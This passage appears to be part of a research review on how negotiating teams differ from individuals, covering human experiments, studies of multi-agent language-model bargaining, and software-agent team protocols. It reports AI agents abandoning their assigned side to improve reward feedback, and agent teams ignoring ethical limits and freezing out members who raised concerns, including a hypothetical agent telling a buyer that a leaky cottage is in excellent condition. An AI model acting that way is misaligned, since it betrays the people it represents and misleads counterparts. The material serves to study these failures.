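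This could explain why the groups demanded more without assuming that their members became more hostile. It predicts that a lone proposer who heard the same argument would demand just as much. If the cause were mutual support or anonymity, the effect should weaken when the proposer is alone again. Robert and Carnevale found that members kept making low offers, which fits the first prediction better, although a new view of what is acceptable could also last after a group breaks up.

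Kugler and colleagues count the Mexico City experiment among those in which groups offered less. But its proposers chose their offers individually, so it cannot show how discussion changes offers.

### Teams that negotiate over several issues

Parties that negotiate over several issues can both gain by trading one issue for another, unlike players in the ultimatum game. Suppose the seller and buyer of a cottage have to settle the moving date and who keeps the furniture. The seller would gain 6 points by winning on the date and 2 by winning on the furniture, while the buyer would gain 2 on the date and 6 on the furniture. If they compromise halfway on both, each gets 4. If the seller chooses the date and the buyer keeps the furniture, each gets 6. But they can make this trade only if each finds out what the other cares about.

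Teams may be better at finding such trades. In both experiments in Thompson, Peterson and Brodt's *Team negotiation* (1996), the parties earned more combined profit when at least one of them was a team than when both were individuals. With a team present, the parties exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately. Teams also found more trades between issues and more points on which both parties wanted the same thing.

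The teams did not gain at the expense of lone opponents, although both teams and individuals believed that a team would have the advantage. Someone negotiating alone could therefore benefit from facing a team, at least when there are trades to discover.

More recently, Hüffmeier, Zerres and colleagues (2019), in *Strong or Weak Synergy?*, challenged the common assumption that teams do better than individuals in such negotiations. Across three negotiation tasks, teams and individuals achieved comparable economic results. In most of their analyses, individuals ended up with better relationships with the other party.

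A team can increase the total value of a deal by asking more questions and noticing more trades, but its members may also put that value at risk by distrusting the other side more and pushing harder for their own share. Together, these studies do not support sending a team merely because several people should do better than one. Whether a team helps probably depends on how much the parties have to gain from trading, since a team would have little to discover if price were the only issue.

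### Group polarisation

Discussion can also push members further in the direction they already lean, an effect called *group polarisation*. Research on this began with a 1961 experiment by James Stoner, who asked people to advise someone choosing between a hard problem with a large reward and several easy problems with small ones. Groups recommended the hard problem, the riskier choice, more often than individuals did. Later studies found that groups could also become more cautious.

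Kugler and colleagues describe several explanations. People may want to appear slightly better than average by the group's standards, so each moves a little further in the direction the others seem to approve of. People who think of themselves as members may also conform to whatever makes their group distinctive. Or they may hear new arguments, mostly in support of the view the majority already holds.

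The last process can occur even if everyone is honest and open-minded. Suppose each of three cottage owners knows two reasons to hold out for a higher price and one reason to accept, and no two owners know the same reasons. After they share everything, each knows six reasons to hold out and three to accept. The ratio is still two to one, but the difference has grown from one to three, so an owner who goes by the difference may insist on a higher price.

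Polarisation could help explain Robert and Carnevale's results if their participants were already inclined to make low offers. It is a less convincing explanation for Bornstein and Yaniv's students, because twelve of the twenty individuals demanded exactly half the money. A discussion that strengthened the most common view should have produced more equal splits, not fewer. The average individual demanded slightly more than half, but the groups went much further than this small lean would suggest.

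Discussion does not always polarise a group. In the experiment by Ambrus and colleagues, members with extreme views later moved towards their group's previous decision. Ambrus and colleagues also suggest a different reason why some earlier experiments found that groups took more risks than individuals and others found that they took fewer. If groups follow their median member, they will seem bolder than individuals when that member is bolder than the average, and more cautious when that member is more cautious. To distinguish this from polarisation, researchers need to ask members for their own choices before and after the discussion, not just compare the group's decision with the average individual's.

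Polarisation also cannot explain the behaviour of members who have no contact with one another, or the harder offers in Anesi and Buisseret's model. The owners in that model change their preferred offer as soon as they know they will share control, before any discussion.

### Information that members fail to share

A side can also make a poor decision because its members do not tell one another what they know. Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara must choose between two buyers for their cottage. All three know of two advantages in the first buyer's offer. The second buyer's offer has three equally important advantages, but each owner knows of only one, and it is a different one for each owner. Alone, each would choose the first buyer, by two advantages to one. If they shared what they knew, all three would choose the second buyer, by three to two. Psychologists call this distribution of information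 a *hidden profile*.

Groups often fail to find the better option in such cases. Kugler and colleagues report that members tend to discuss and repeat what most of them already know rather than facts known to only a few. Members also treat commonly known facts as more important and think more highly of people who mention them.

Chance also favours facts that everyone knows. If each owner has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a fact known to only one. All three advantages of the second buyer's offer would come up one time in eight. The owners could therefore talk at length, agree unanimously and still choose the worse offer.

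This process counteracts the information sharing in the earlier example, where three owners shared good news about their cottage and then refused an offer of 90. If they had discussed only what they all knew already, they would have accepted 90 for a cottage worth 105. Poor information sharing can therefore make a side behave more like its uninformed members, so comparing the side with those members would not reveal the problem.

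It may also explain why teams do not always do better than individuals in negotiations over several issues. A team gains little from having a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer if they discuss only the price. The results of Hüffmeier and colleagues fit this explanation, but they also fit others, such as that the individuals were already good at finding trades.

Failure to share information cannot explain the high demands in Bornstein and Yaniv's experiments, because every member knew the rules, the amount of money and the value of each point. It is also not a plausible cause of competition in the prisoner's dilemma, where all members see the same payoffs. In these games, a member can instead contribute an argument or an expectation about the other side.

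## What groups of language-model agents do that single agents do not

Discussion can change how people bargain, and language-model agents also change their choices after dealing with one another. Researchers can study the change in more detail in agents than in people, because they can give the same agent any memory and record what it chooses.

### Agreeing on a word

The best-documented case is the word-matching experiment by Flint and colleagues, a version of the *naming game*. Each agent gained 100 points if its word matched its partner's and lost 50 if it did not, and it remembered its last five encounters. Its instructions mentioned only one other player, although its partner kept changing. Every group consisted of copies of a single model: Qwen's QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.1.

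For eleven pairs of words, the researchers compared the word an agent chose when its memory was empty with the word that groups of 24 agents settled on over 1,000 runs. Interaction amplified some preferences, created others and reversed a few. GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than this leaning alone would suggest. The agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". The agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups favoured "gay".

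A simplified example shows how memory can reverse a preference. Suppose each agent remembers only its last encounter. In the first round, it chooses word A with 60 per cent probability. After a match, it repeats the word that worked, and after a mismatch, it chooses A only 40 per cent of the time. In a large group with new pairs every round, the share choosing A falls to 55 per cent in the second round, 45 per cent in the fourth and 19 per cent in the tenth. Eventually everyone chooses B, despite the agents' initial preference for A, because they favour B after a mismatch.

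A pair of agents settles on A slightly more often than B, whereas a large group of the same agents favours B. The pair has a 36 per cent chance of matching on A in the first round and a 16 per cent chance of matching on B, and once the two agents match, they repeat that word for ever. Including games that begin with a mismatch, the pair settles on A 51 per cent of the time.

A real agent that remembers five encounters can have any of 1,365 memories. Flint and colleagues tabulated the probability of each choice given each memory, then used the table to simulate groups too large to run directly. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

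### How group size changes the result

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time, rising to 72 per cent with ten agents, 98 per cent with 100 and essentially 100 per cent with 1,000. A few early matches can lead everyone in a small group to settle on either word, but these accidents tend to cancel out in large groups, so the agents' usual responses to their memories determine the result.

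The group size at which the result became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", while Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Group size could also change which word won. Llama agents preferred "straight" when tested alone, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Testing one agent and a group of three would have missed this reversal. Large Llama groups often failed to agree on two other pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more".

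Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the simulations used up to a million agents. The senior author, Andrea Baronchelli, concludes in the same piece that testing a single group size is not enough, because behaviour can change in kind as a group grows.

These results show that interaction can reverse a choice, but not how often it would do so in a negotiation. The naming game has no opposing side, and both words earn the same reward, so an agent loses nothing by giving up the one it first preferred. An agent selling a cottage would lose money by giving up its price, which might make it harder to sway. The researchers also used models that are now old and chose word pairs already known to reveal bias. They use "bias" for any gap between what agents choose alone and what their group settles on, whether or not the result is objectionable.

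### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised an earlier naming-game study by some of the same researchers. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing research from their training data instead of forming their own convention.

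Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models they asked all assumed they had a single partner, in which case it makes sense to stick to the first word that works. If everyone in a large group did this, different pairs would stick to different words and the group would never agree. They also note that a small minority of agents committed to one word could overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the agents were following a memorised script.

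The reply is convincing about which word wins, because an agent cannot work out from the rules of a coordination game which of two equally good words a group will choose, or that the choice will change when the group grows to six. But memorised research could be a serious problem in tests of bargaining. In informal tests by Flint Ashery and colleagues, most models cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. An agent that offers 40 per cent may be repeating findings about people from its training data.

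### Eight agents bargaining over one number

The group bargaining experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* is closer to a real negotiation. Eight agents argue over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some represent businesses that want a higher limit, and the others represent residents who want a lower one. The researchers varied the number of business agents from one to seven. They used 87 test scenarios, and each negotiation lasted six rounds.

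In each round, every agent proposes a value and gives a reason. The agents then score one another's proposals from 0 to 1 and add comments. The value moves by the average of the proposed changes, with more weight given to proposals that the other agents scored highly. Suppose a noise limit is 60 decibels, seven residents propose 55 and one business owner proposes 70. If all the scores are equal, the limit falls to about 57.

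The researchers count a *violation* whenever an agent fails to propose a change in its own side's direction. For example, a business owner commits a violation by proposing 58 or by proposing to leave the limit at 60. The violation rate is the share of scenarios with at least one violation by any agent in any round. Each scenario contains 48 proposals, so this rate can be high even if individual agents rarely commit violations. If each proposal had an independent 1 per cent chance of being a violation, 38 per cent of scenarios would contain at least one, and with a 5 per cent chance, 91 per cent would.

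Violations were least common when the sides were fairly balanced, such as five against three, and much more common when they were split one against seven or seven against one. In some rounds, more agents committed violations than the smaller side had members, so some of them must have been on the larger side.

With the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, most of the increase in role violations came right after the first round. The GPT models kept to their roles at first, but their violations often rose faster from about the third round. Violations stayed low throughout for a version of the Qwen model trained on examples of agents keeping to their roles and breaking them, so the drift is not inevitable.

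### Why the agents left their side

After each round, an agent receives feedback equal to the actual change in the value divided by the change it proposed, capped at −1 and 1. The business owner who proposed raising the noise limit by 10 saw it fall by about 3, so the feedback was about −0.3. If this agent had instead proposed lowering the limit by 1, to 59, the limit would have fallen by 4.5 and the agent would have received the maximum feedback of 1. An outnumbered agent can therefore improve its feedback by proposing a small change in the other side's direction.

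An agent that switches sides may also be following its main instruction. Under the instructions for the noise example, a business owner "generally" prefers a higher limit, but its overall objective is to maximise its reward over repeated rounds. A human representative would face a similar conflict if an employer asked for higher prices but paid a bonus for agreeing with the buyer.

The researchers suggest that outnumbered agents try other strategies after poor feedback and keep those that earn more. They also suggest that the agents' written comments spread the majority's view, and that one agent's defection encourages others on its side to defect. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. Every agent sees its own past rewards, its place in a ranking, and the other agents' proposals, rewards and comments, so learning from rewards and social influence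 always occur together.

In a second game from the same study, early results affected how many agents took part later. Eight agents each decided whether to join a scheme that paid off only if enough of them took part. In one version, each had a million dollars and could invest it in a shared pool. When the scheme needed only two or four participants, early success encouraged more agents to join over three rounds. When it needed six or eight, early failures drove participation down, often to almost zero. Training some agents not to join lowered participation in the first round, but participation rose again when the scheme was easy to complete.

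### Three representatives and one vote

Agents can also reach a bad result while firmly pursuing their own interests. Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a model play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative chose a plan, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payment.

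Ali ran twelve games with GPT-4.1, each in two versions, in which the groups' interests conflicted but one available plan would have benefited everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback would have. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited all three groups. All 15 harmful deals would have failed if the votes cast under majority rule had needed to be unanimous, so much of the difference comes from the voting rule itself.

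The proposers adapted poorly to the stricter unanimity rule. A plan that hurt anyone was likely to fail, but in 22 of 24 cases they did not offer the plan that benefited everyone.

Ali then ran 60 games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, all requiring a unanimous vote. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second voted no, and everyone received the fallback. Yet the first representative could have earned 57 points from another plan that also benefited everyone.

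Plans that benefited everyone passed in 6 of the 60 games. When Ali gave another copy of each proposer the same information plus a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Choosing among the four plans at random would have produced an acceptable proposal about half the time, so the proposers without the count did much worse than chance. The voters approved all 37 proposals that benefited everyone, and the representative whose group stood to lose rejected each of the other 83.

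This is a clear example of a group ending with a result that every member likes less than an available alternative. But the proposer belonged to the group and nobody outside it took part, so the games only show how representatives can fail to agree among themselves. They don't show how a team would deal with a buyer.

### When one agent does as well as six

Some results that seem to depend on interaction between agents also occur without it. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, re-examined a game in which six parties negotiate over a sports complex. A deal needs the approval of at least five parties, including both parties that hold vetoes. In the original version, the agents talk over several rounds. García and colleagues compared this with a single agent that proposed a deal without hearing from anyone else.

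With GPT-4o mini, the six agents found an acceptable deal in 80 per cent of runs. The single agent did so in 90 per cent of runs when it made one attempt and 80 per cent when it revised its plan over six steps. With the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B, the six agents succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, and the single agent also found an acceptable deal.

The design of the game explains much of this. Only one party makes the final proposal, and the program votes for the other five, accepting the deal for each party whose minimum score it meets. Those five agents can therefore affect the result only by persuading the proposer. The proposer may already know enough without them, because the game's description reveals a lot about what the parties want. An agent can guess, for example, that the Environmental League will oppose permanent damage to wildlife.

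The study shows that this game is a poor test of whether communication helps, but it does not show that communication is useless elsewhere. The study is also small, with ten runs for most versions. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 44 and 97 per cent. The single Qwen agent always gave the same answer, so repeating its runs would have added no information.

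There are also theoretical reasons to expect little from discussion. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update their beliefs after hearing one another's answers. An agent may become more or less confident in the right answer during a debate, but its confidence stays the same on average, so most of the improvement over a single agent comes from majority voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains that this result holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, and contrasts it with a theory by Hu and colleagues in which discussion can do better than a majority vote.

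Discussion can change what a negotiating side does by making its members' votes more alike, even if it doesn't change how likely the average member is to accept an offer. Suppose a side accepts only when all three of its agents agree, and each agent would accept half the time. If they vote independently, the side accepts one time in eight. It accepts half the time if the agents talk first and all adopt the view of one agent chosen at random.

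Discussion may also shift agents' judgments in a particular direction when a question has no agreed right answer. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups. On average, the groups were more willing to accept harm to one person for the greater good, although several models did not follow this pattern. Whether to accept an offer is partly such a question, because it depends on the members' values as well as on facts.

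### Losing instructions when agents divide the work

Agents on the same side may also behave differently because each handles only part of the task. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. The teams wrote business proposals or software for twelve tasks in which commercial success conflicted with ethical behaviour. The researchers graded business results and ethics separately, and based the ethics grades for the business proposals on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

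With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' business proposals scored 0.55 higher than a single agent's for commercial quality and 0.48 lower for ethics, both on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap. Human graders also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

Shen and colleagues found two likely reasons in the agents' messages. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, often ignored ethical limits that were not in their instructions. Agents who raised concerns had little influence, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

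A negotiating team could fail in the same way. Suppose the cottage owners tell their agents to mention that the roof leaks. One agent researches prices, a second plans the offers and a third writes to the buyer. If the second agent passes on only the price, the third may tell the buyer that the cottage is in excellent condition. A single agent doing all three jobs would have had the instruction about the roof in its context when it wrote to the buyer.

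The results varied with the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap for business proposals fell to 0.05. The gap also almost disappeared in a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at 0.14 in one about recommending news articles. GPT-4.1 showed a difference in only some scenarios. Training a model to behave well alone can therefore improve its behaviour in a team, but researchers still have to test the team to find out whether it has.

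### Few experiments test a team against a counterpart

As of 2026, few experiments have put several language-model agents on one side of a deal. Most research gives each side one agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, studies bargaining between pairs of agents in supply chains and compares the agents with ideally rational negotiators, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both.

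The sales team in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* is one of the few exceptions. Its three agents vote on which of their drafts to send, and the first agent's vote breaks ties. If each agent votes for its own draft, the customer receives the first agent's message, as if that agent had worked alone. The three are also less independent than they look, because a separate "Director" agent gives them a common strategy.

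The noise-limit experiment also has several agents on each side, but they never combine their proposals into a single offer. Ali's representatives vote under a stated rule, but they have no outside party to negotiate with. Neither experiment includes a single agent doing the same task, so neither can directly measure how a side's behavior differs from that of its members.

### A test that separates the causes

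A better test would compare a single agent, a team whose members don't interact, and a team whose members do, all in the same negotiation. Each would first face a counterpart that makes the same offers whatever the other side does, and then one that adapts its offers.

Suppose three agents with identical instructions decide by majority vote whether to accept an offer of 90 for a cottage. The figures below are invented to show how the test would work.

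| Version, with a fixed offer | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|
| One agent deciding alone | 60% |
| Three separate answers, combined by majority | 65% |
| Three agents who know they share control but have no contact | 50% |
| Three agents who talk before voting | 40% |

The team accepts less often by 20 percentage points between the first and last rows. The rows in between make it possible to separate three effects: the voting rule raised acceptance by 5 points, knowing about shared control lowered it by 15, and talking lowered it by another 10. The third row is necessary because members may change their votes once they know that others will vote too. If the agents were copies that nearly always gave the same answer, the second row would be close to the first.

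An experimenter can measure the counterpart's effect by recording the offers it makes to a team and replaying them to a single agent. Suppose a buyer that adapts to the seller offers a team 95 and a lone agent 85. If the lone agent also accepts 95, the team got the better price because the buyer responded to it differently, not because its agents judged offers differently. Changing only how many agents the buyer believes it faces would separate the effect of its expectations about teams from the effect of what the team says.

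| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One agent's answers, before and after applying the rule | The decision rule |
| Separate agents, with and without knowing they share control | The effect of sharing control |
| Teams with and without contact | Interaction between members |
| The same side against fixed and adaptive counterparts | The counterpart's adaptation |
| The effect of contact in small and large teams | How interaction changes with size |

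Changing a team's size also changes how often it accepts under a given rule, so the experimenter has to separate this from other effects of size. One way is to test teams of 3, 9 and 27, with a third of each team's members at each of the reservation values 60, 80 and 100. The lowest value is then always 60, the median 80 and the highest 100. If every member votes according to its value, a team's answer to any offer will be the same at all three sizes. Agents make errors, so each size also needs a non-interacting team for comparison. Adding a team of six would help detect effects like the reversal among Llama agents, although it would need a rule for tied votes.

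An experiment with several rounds of negotiation should separate the effect of remembering rewards from the effect of social influence. Four versions are enough: agents see their own past rewards, the other members' messages, both or neither. If outnumbered agents still changed sides when they saw only their own rewards, social pressure could not be the cause. The messages would also have to leave out the other members' results, or agents could learn about rewards from the messages.

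If each of three agents knows something different about the cottage, a fair comparison also needs a single agent that knows everything the three know. Otherwise, the team may do better only because it has more information. The single agent should also have as many attempts to revise its answer as the team has turns to speak. García and colleagues included a six-step version for this kind of comparison.

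The deal should not resemble a famous experiment, since a model may repeat the published results. Changing the story, the payoffs and the order of the terms would make this less likely. The experimenter should also test several current models, because the difference between teams and single agents changed so much from one Claude model to the next. The experimenter would need about 200 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 80 and 90 per cent.

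## Protocols for teams of software negotiators

A negotiating team needs a *protocol*, a set of rules that determines which offers the team sends, which it accepts, and when it consults its members. In the 2010s, Victor Sanchez-Anguix, Vicente Julian, Vicente Botti and Ana García-Fornes of the Polytechnic University of Valencia designed four protocols for teams of software agents and tested them in simulations. Their agents follow fixed formulas instead of using language models, so the researchers could prove some facts about what a team will do.

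In all four designs, the team and the counterpart take turns making offers until one accepts or a deadline passes. Each member scores every package from 0 to 1 and keeps its scores private, even from its teammates. In each round, a member has an *aspiration level*, the lowest score it will currently settle for. This level starts near 1 and falls to the member's reservation value r by the deadline T:

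s(t) = 1 − (1 − r)(t/T)^(1/β).

t is the current round and β controls how quickly a member concedes. Halfway to the deadline, a member with a reservation value of 0.2 demands 0.80 if β is 0.5, but only 0.43 if β is 2.

### Four ways to decide

Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues (2016), in *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance*, compare the four designs.

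| Design | Offer the team sends | When the team accepts an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | One member's choice | That member agrees |
| Majority voting | The proposal with the most approvals | More than half agree |
| Borda voting | The proposal with the highest Borda score | Everyone agrees |
| Unanimity mediator | A package built to satisfy everyone | Everyone agrees |

A representative is one team member that negotiates alone and never consults the others. It follows its own preferences because it has no information about theirs.

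The other designs use a mediator that consults the members before every offer and after every reply. Under majority voting, each member privately proposes a package. Many packages may exactly meet a member's aspiration level, so the member proposes one that resembles both the counterpart's last offer and the team's. The mediator shows everyone the proposals, the members mark each one acceptable or not, and the package with the most approvals goes to the counterpart.

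Borda voting starts with the same kind of proposals, but members rank them. The team also accepts an incoming offer only if everyone agrees. However, it can send an offer that leaves a member below its aspiration level, because a package can win the vote without satisfying everyone.

The counterpart never learns that it is facing a team, so a strict approval rule cannot get the team a better offer the way a known unanimity rule did for the cottage owners.

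### How the mediator builds an offer

The fourth design prevents the team from sending an offer that leaves any member below its aspiration level. *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with three buyers, here called Anna, Boris and Clara. They all want a low price, high quality and a late payment date, but they weight these issues differently. The table shows the most points each buyer can get from each issue, out of a total of 100.

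| | Price | Quality | Payment date | Aspiration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Boris | 30 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Clara | 90 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose the price can range from €0 to €100 and quality from 0 to 100. The mediator estimates that the payment date matters least to the seller, so it settles the date first. Anna and Boris ask for the latest date and get 20 points each. Clara has already said she does not care about the date, so the mediator does not ask her.

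All three then ask for the highest quality, which brings Anna to 30 points, Boris to 70 and Clara to 10. Boris has reached his aspiration level and drops out. Anna needs 20 more points, so she asks for a price of €71. Clara needs 40 more and asks for €56. The mediator chooses the lower price, and the finished offer gives Anna 61 points, Boris 83 and Clara 50.

The seller replies with a price of €70 and the same quality and date. The buyers' aspiration levels for the next round are 30 for Anna, 60 for Boris and 45 for Clara, and this offer is worth 51, 79 and 37 to them, respectively. Clara refuses, so the team makes another offer, although it would have accepted under majority voting.

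The order of the issues makes a big difference to the team's offer. If the mediator had started with the price, Boris would have asked for €0, because even a free item would give him only 30 of the 70 points he wants. He would then have asked for a quality of 80, and the mediator would have left the payment date to the seller. A seller who cares mainly about price would be much less likely to accept this offer.

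The mediator has to guess what the counterpart cares about. It adds up how much the counterpart concedes on each issue early in the talks, and puts the issues with the smallest totals last because it assumes the counterpart concedes least on the issues it values most.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds because a member who can reach its aspiration level on the current issue gets at least the value it asks for, and a member who cannot asks for the best possible value and gets it. A member still short at the last issue therefore has the best value on all the others. The last issue must then be enough, since the best values add up to 100 points and no aspiration level is higher. After a member drops out, later issues can only add to its score.

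All of this assumes that the members want to move each issue in the same direction, even if they care about it to different degrees, so that one member's demand never hurts another member. The mediator thereby avoids the harm seen in the rental contract, where the owners took majority votes on separate terms and every change hurt one of them. If Anna wanted to pay early and Boris wanted to pay late, the mediator could not choose a date by taking the more demanding answer. The proof also assumes that points from different issues add up and that members answer accurately.

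The offer may still miss opportunities for trade. In the example, a quality of 80 and a price of €53 would also satisfy everyone, with 61 points for Anna, 74 for Boris and 50 for Clara. A seller who gave quality even a fifth as much weight as price would prefer this package. The mediator misses this package because it does not return to an issue after settling it.

### Issues on which members disagree

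*Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016) extends the mediator's method to teams whose members agree on some issues but may disagree on others. In the paper's example, travellers booking a hotel all want a low price and a low cancellation fee, but may disagree about meals, room type, payment method, the view and a free extra. The last five issues allow 4,200 combinations.

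Before the talks, each traveller lists the combinations of other issues that they could never accept, even with the best possible price and cancellation fee. Suppose Anna's reservation value is 50 points, and the best price and fee would give her 30. She lists every combination of the other issues worth less than 20 points to her. The mediator then bans every combination on anyone's list.

In each round, the members propose allowed combinations and choose one by Borda vote. The mediator then builds the rest of the offer as before, and every member must still approve incoming offers. The guarantee is weaker because, although every deal gives each member at least its reservation value, an offer may leave a member below its aspiration level for the round if the vote chose a combination it dislikes.

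The bans can leave the team with little to offer. When every member had a reservation value of 0.5, teams with similar preferences banned 24 per cent of the combinations and teams with dissimilar preferences banned 73 per cent. At 0.65, these figures rose to 74 and 91 per cent. With this higher reservation value, dissimilar teams reached a deal in only 18 per cent of negotiations with Agent K, a tough negotiator that won a 2010 competition for software agents.

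Team members did better against Agent K if they learned which combinations their teammates and the counterpart were likely to accept. In dissimilar teams, learning raised the product of the four members' scores from 0.17 to 0.21. The product was 0.07 under the older Borda design. Learning also helped when two teams negotiated with each other. When nobody learned, half of 160 negotiations between teams failed, and both teams did better when the members of at least one team learned.

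### Which design did best

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues' main comparison covers only issues that all team members want to move in the same direction, so it suits the unanimity mediator. Each team of four negotiated the price, cancellation fee, payment deadline and bar discount for a week in a Rome hotel. The researchers selected 100 teams with very similar preferences and 100 with very dissimilar ones, and planned 4,800 negotiations for each combination of conditions.

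The table shows results when both parties had 30 to 60 rounds and conceded slowly at first. A failed negotiation counts as 0.

| Design | Similar team, average score | Similar team, worst-off member | Dissimilar team, average score | Dissimilar team, worst-off member | Dissimilar team, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 20 |
| Majority voting | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 26 |
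| Borda voting | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 31 |
| Unanimity mediator | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 31 |

The mediator did best for both kinds of team, and its advantage over the representative was much larger when members had dissimilar preferences. It no longer did best when the counterpart conceded very quickly. Dissimilar teams then averaged 0.80 in 17 rounds with Borda voting and 0.76 in 26 rounds with the mediator. A counterpart that concedes early on every issue gives few clues about which issues it values, so the mediator often settles them in a poor order.

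Unanimity hurt results most when the team had only 5 to 10 rounds and its counterpart had 30 to 60 and conceded slowly. Among similar teams, deals averaged 0.42 with the mediator and 0.32 with a representative. But the representative closed 2,695 deals and the mediator only 1,925, so the representative did slightly better overall.

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues report that 26 per cent of negotiations failed with a representative, 33 per cent with majority voting, 48 per cent with Borda voting and 46 per cent with the mediator. They give these rates for dissimilar teams, but the rates probably belong to similar teams. They closely match the deal counts for similar teams if each design played 3,600 negotiations instead of 4,800, and the average scores also fit 3,600.

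A team with more time than its counterpart can also lose deals by conceding too slowly. Similar teams faced a counterpart that conceded very quickly but had only 5 to 10 rounds. They closed 95 per cent of deals when they planned for the same deadline, but 45 per cent when they planned for 30 to 60 rounds, because the counterpart often left while the team was still demanding a lot.

Members can make unanimity easier by giving up their say on issues they care little about. In a test with short deadlines, letting members give up issues worth up to a fifth of their total score cut failures from 404 to 91 out of 4,800. But the average score fell from 0.60 to 0.55, so Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues recommend that members give up only issues that do not matter to them at all.

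Larger teams did slightly worse. As teams grew from four members to eight, the average score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and the worst-off member's score from 0.48 to 0.41. The researchers expected scores to fall more under unanimity than under majority voting, but in most conditions they did not. Members in these simulations all concede as the deadline approaches and prefer the same direction on every issue, so adding a member with a veto lowers scores less than it would if members refused offers independently.

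### Counterparts that compete, match or concede

Most counterparts in these simulations conceded on a fixed timetable. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) instead used agents from the software negotiation competitions. Competitors hardly concede, matchers concede when the other party does, and conceders concede regardless. A team of three negotiated with each agent ten times. The table gives the members' average scores when the teams with mediators conceded very late.

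| Design | Competitor that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers | Agent K, a competitor | Nice Tit-for-Tat, a matcher | Agent Smith, a conceder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Majority voting | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Borda voting | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Unanimity mediator | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The unanimity mediator came first or statistically tied for first against all four opponents. The representative did about as well against the matcher, but failed to reach any deal with the competitor that made take-it-or-leave-it offers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the designs, because the representative used Agent K's bargaining strategy while the other teams followed a timetable. Every team also had the same three sets of preferences, so the ranking might differ for a team with other preferences.

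Holding out against a conceder may also damage the relationship and make the conceder unwilling to negotiate with the team again. Against Agent Smith, the mediator's team averaged 0.68 when it conceded moderately late and 0.97 when it conceded very late, but the product of everyone's scores, including Agent Smith's, fell from 0.16 to 0.04.

### Members who exaggerate

The unanimity mediator acts on the most demanding answer, so a member may have an incentive to ask for more than it needs. Suppose Clara needs 40 points from the price but asks for 50. The team then offers €44 instead of €56. If the seller accepts, Clara gets 60 points instead of 50 and Anna and Boris also gain, but everyone loses if the seller leaves.

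Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues tested teams in which one to four members asked for 25, 50 or 75 per cent more than they needed. Some of these members also kept making demands after reaching their aspiration levels. With long deadlines, the team's average score was about 0.71 when everyone was honest and 0.68 to 0.69 when all four exaggerated the most. Failed negotiations rose from 206 to 324 out of 4,800.

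The researchers conclude that members have little incentive to exaggerate. But they report only the team's average score, which could stay the same even if the exaggerating member gained at the other three's expense. To measure the incentive, they would have to compare that member's own score with and without exaggeration.

In the extended protocol, a member can also exaggerate by banning combinations it would actually accept. Any deal would still be acceptable to everyone, but the team would have fewer ways to reach one. The tests with different reservation values suggest that a member who expects a soft counterpart may gain by pretending to need more. High values improved the members' results against three softer counterparts without causing any failures, but they led to many failures against Agent K when members had dissimilar preferences.

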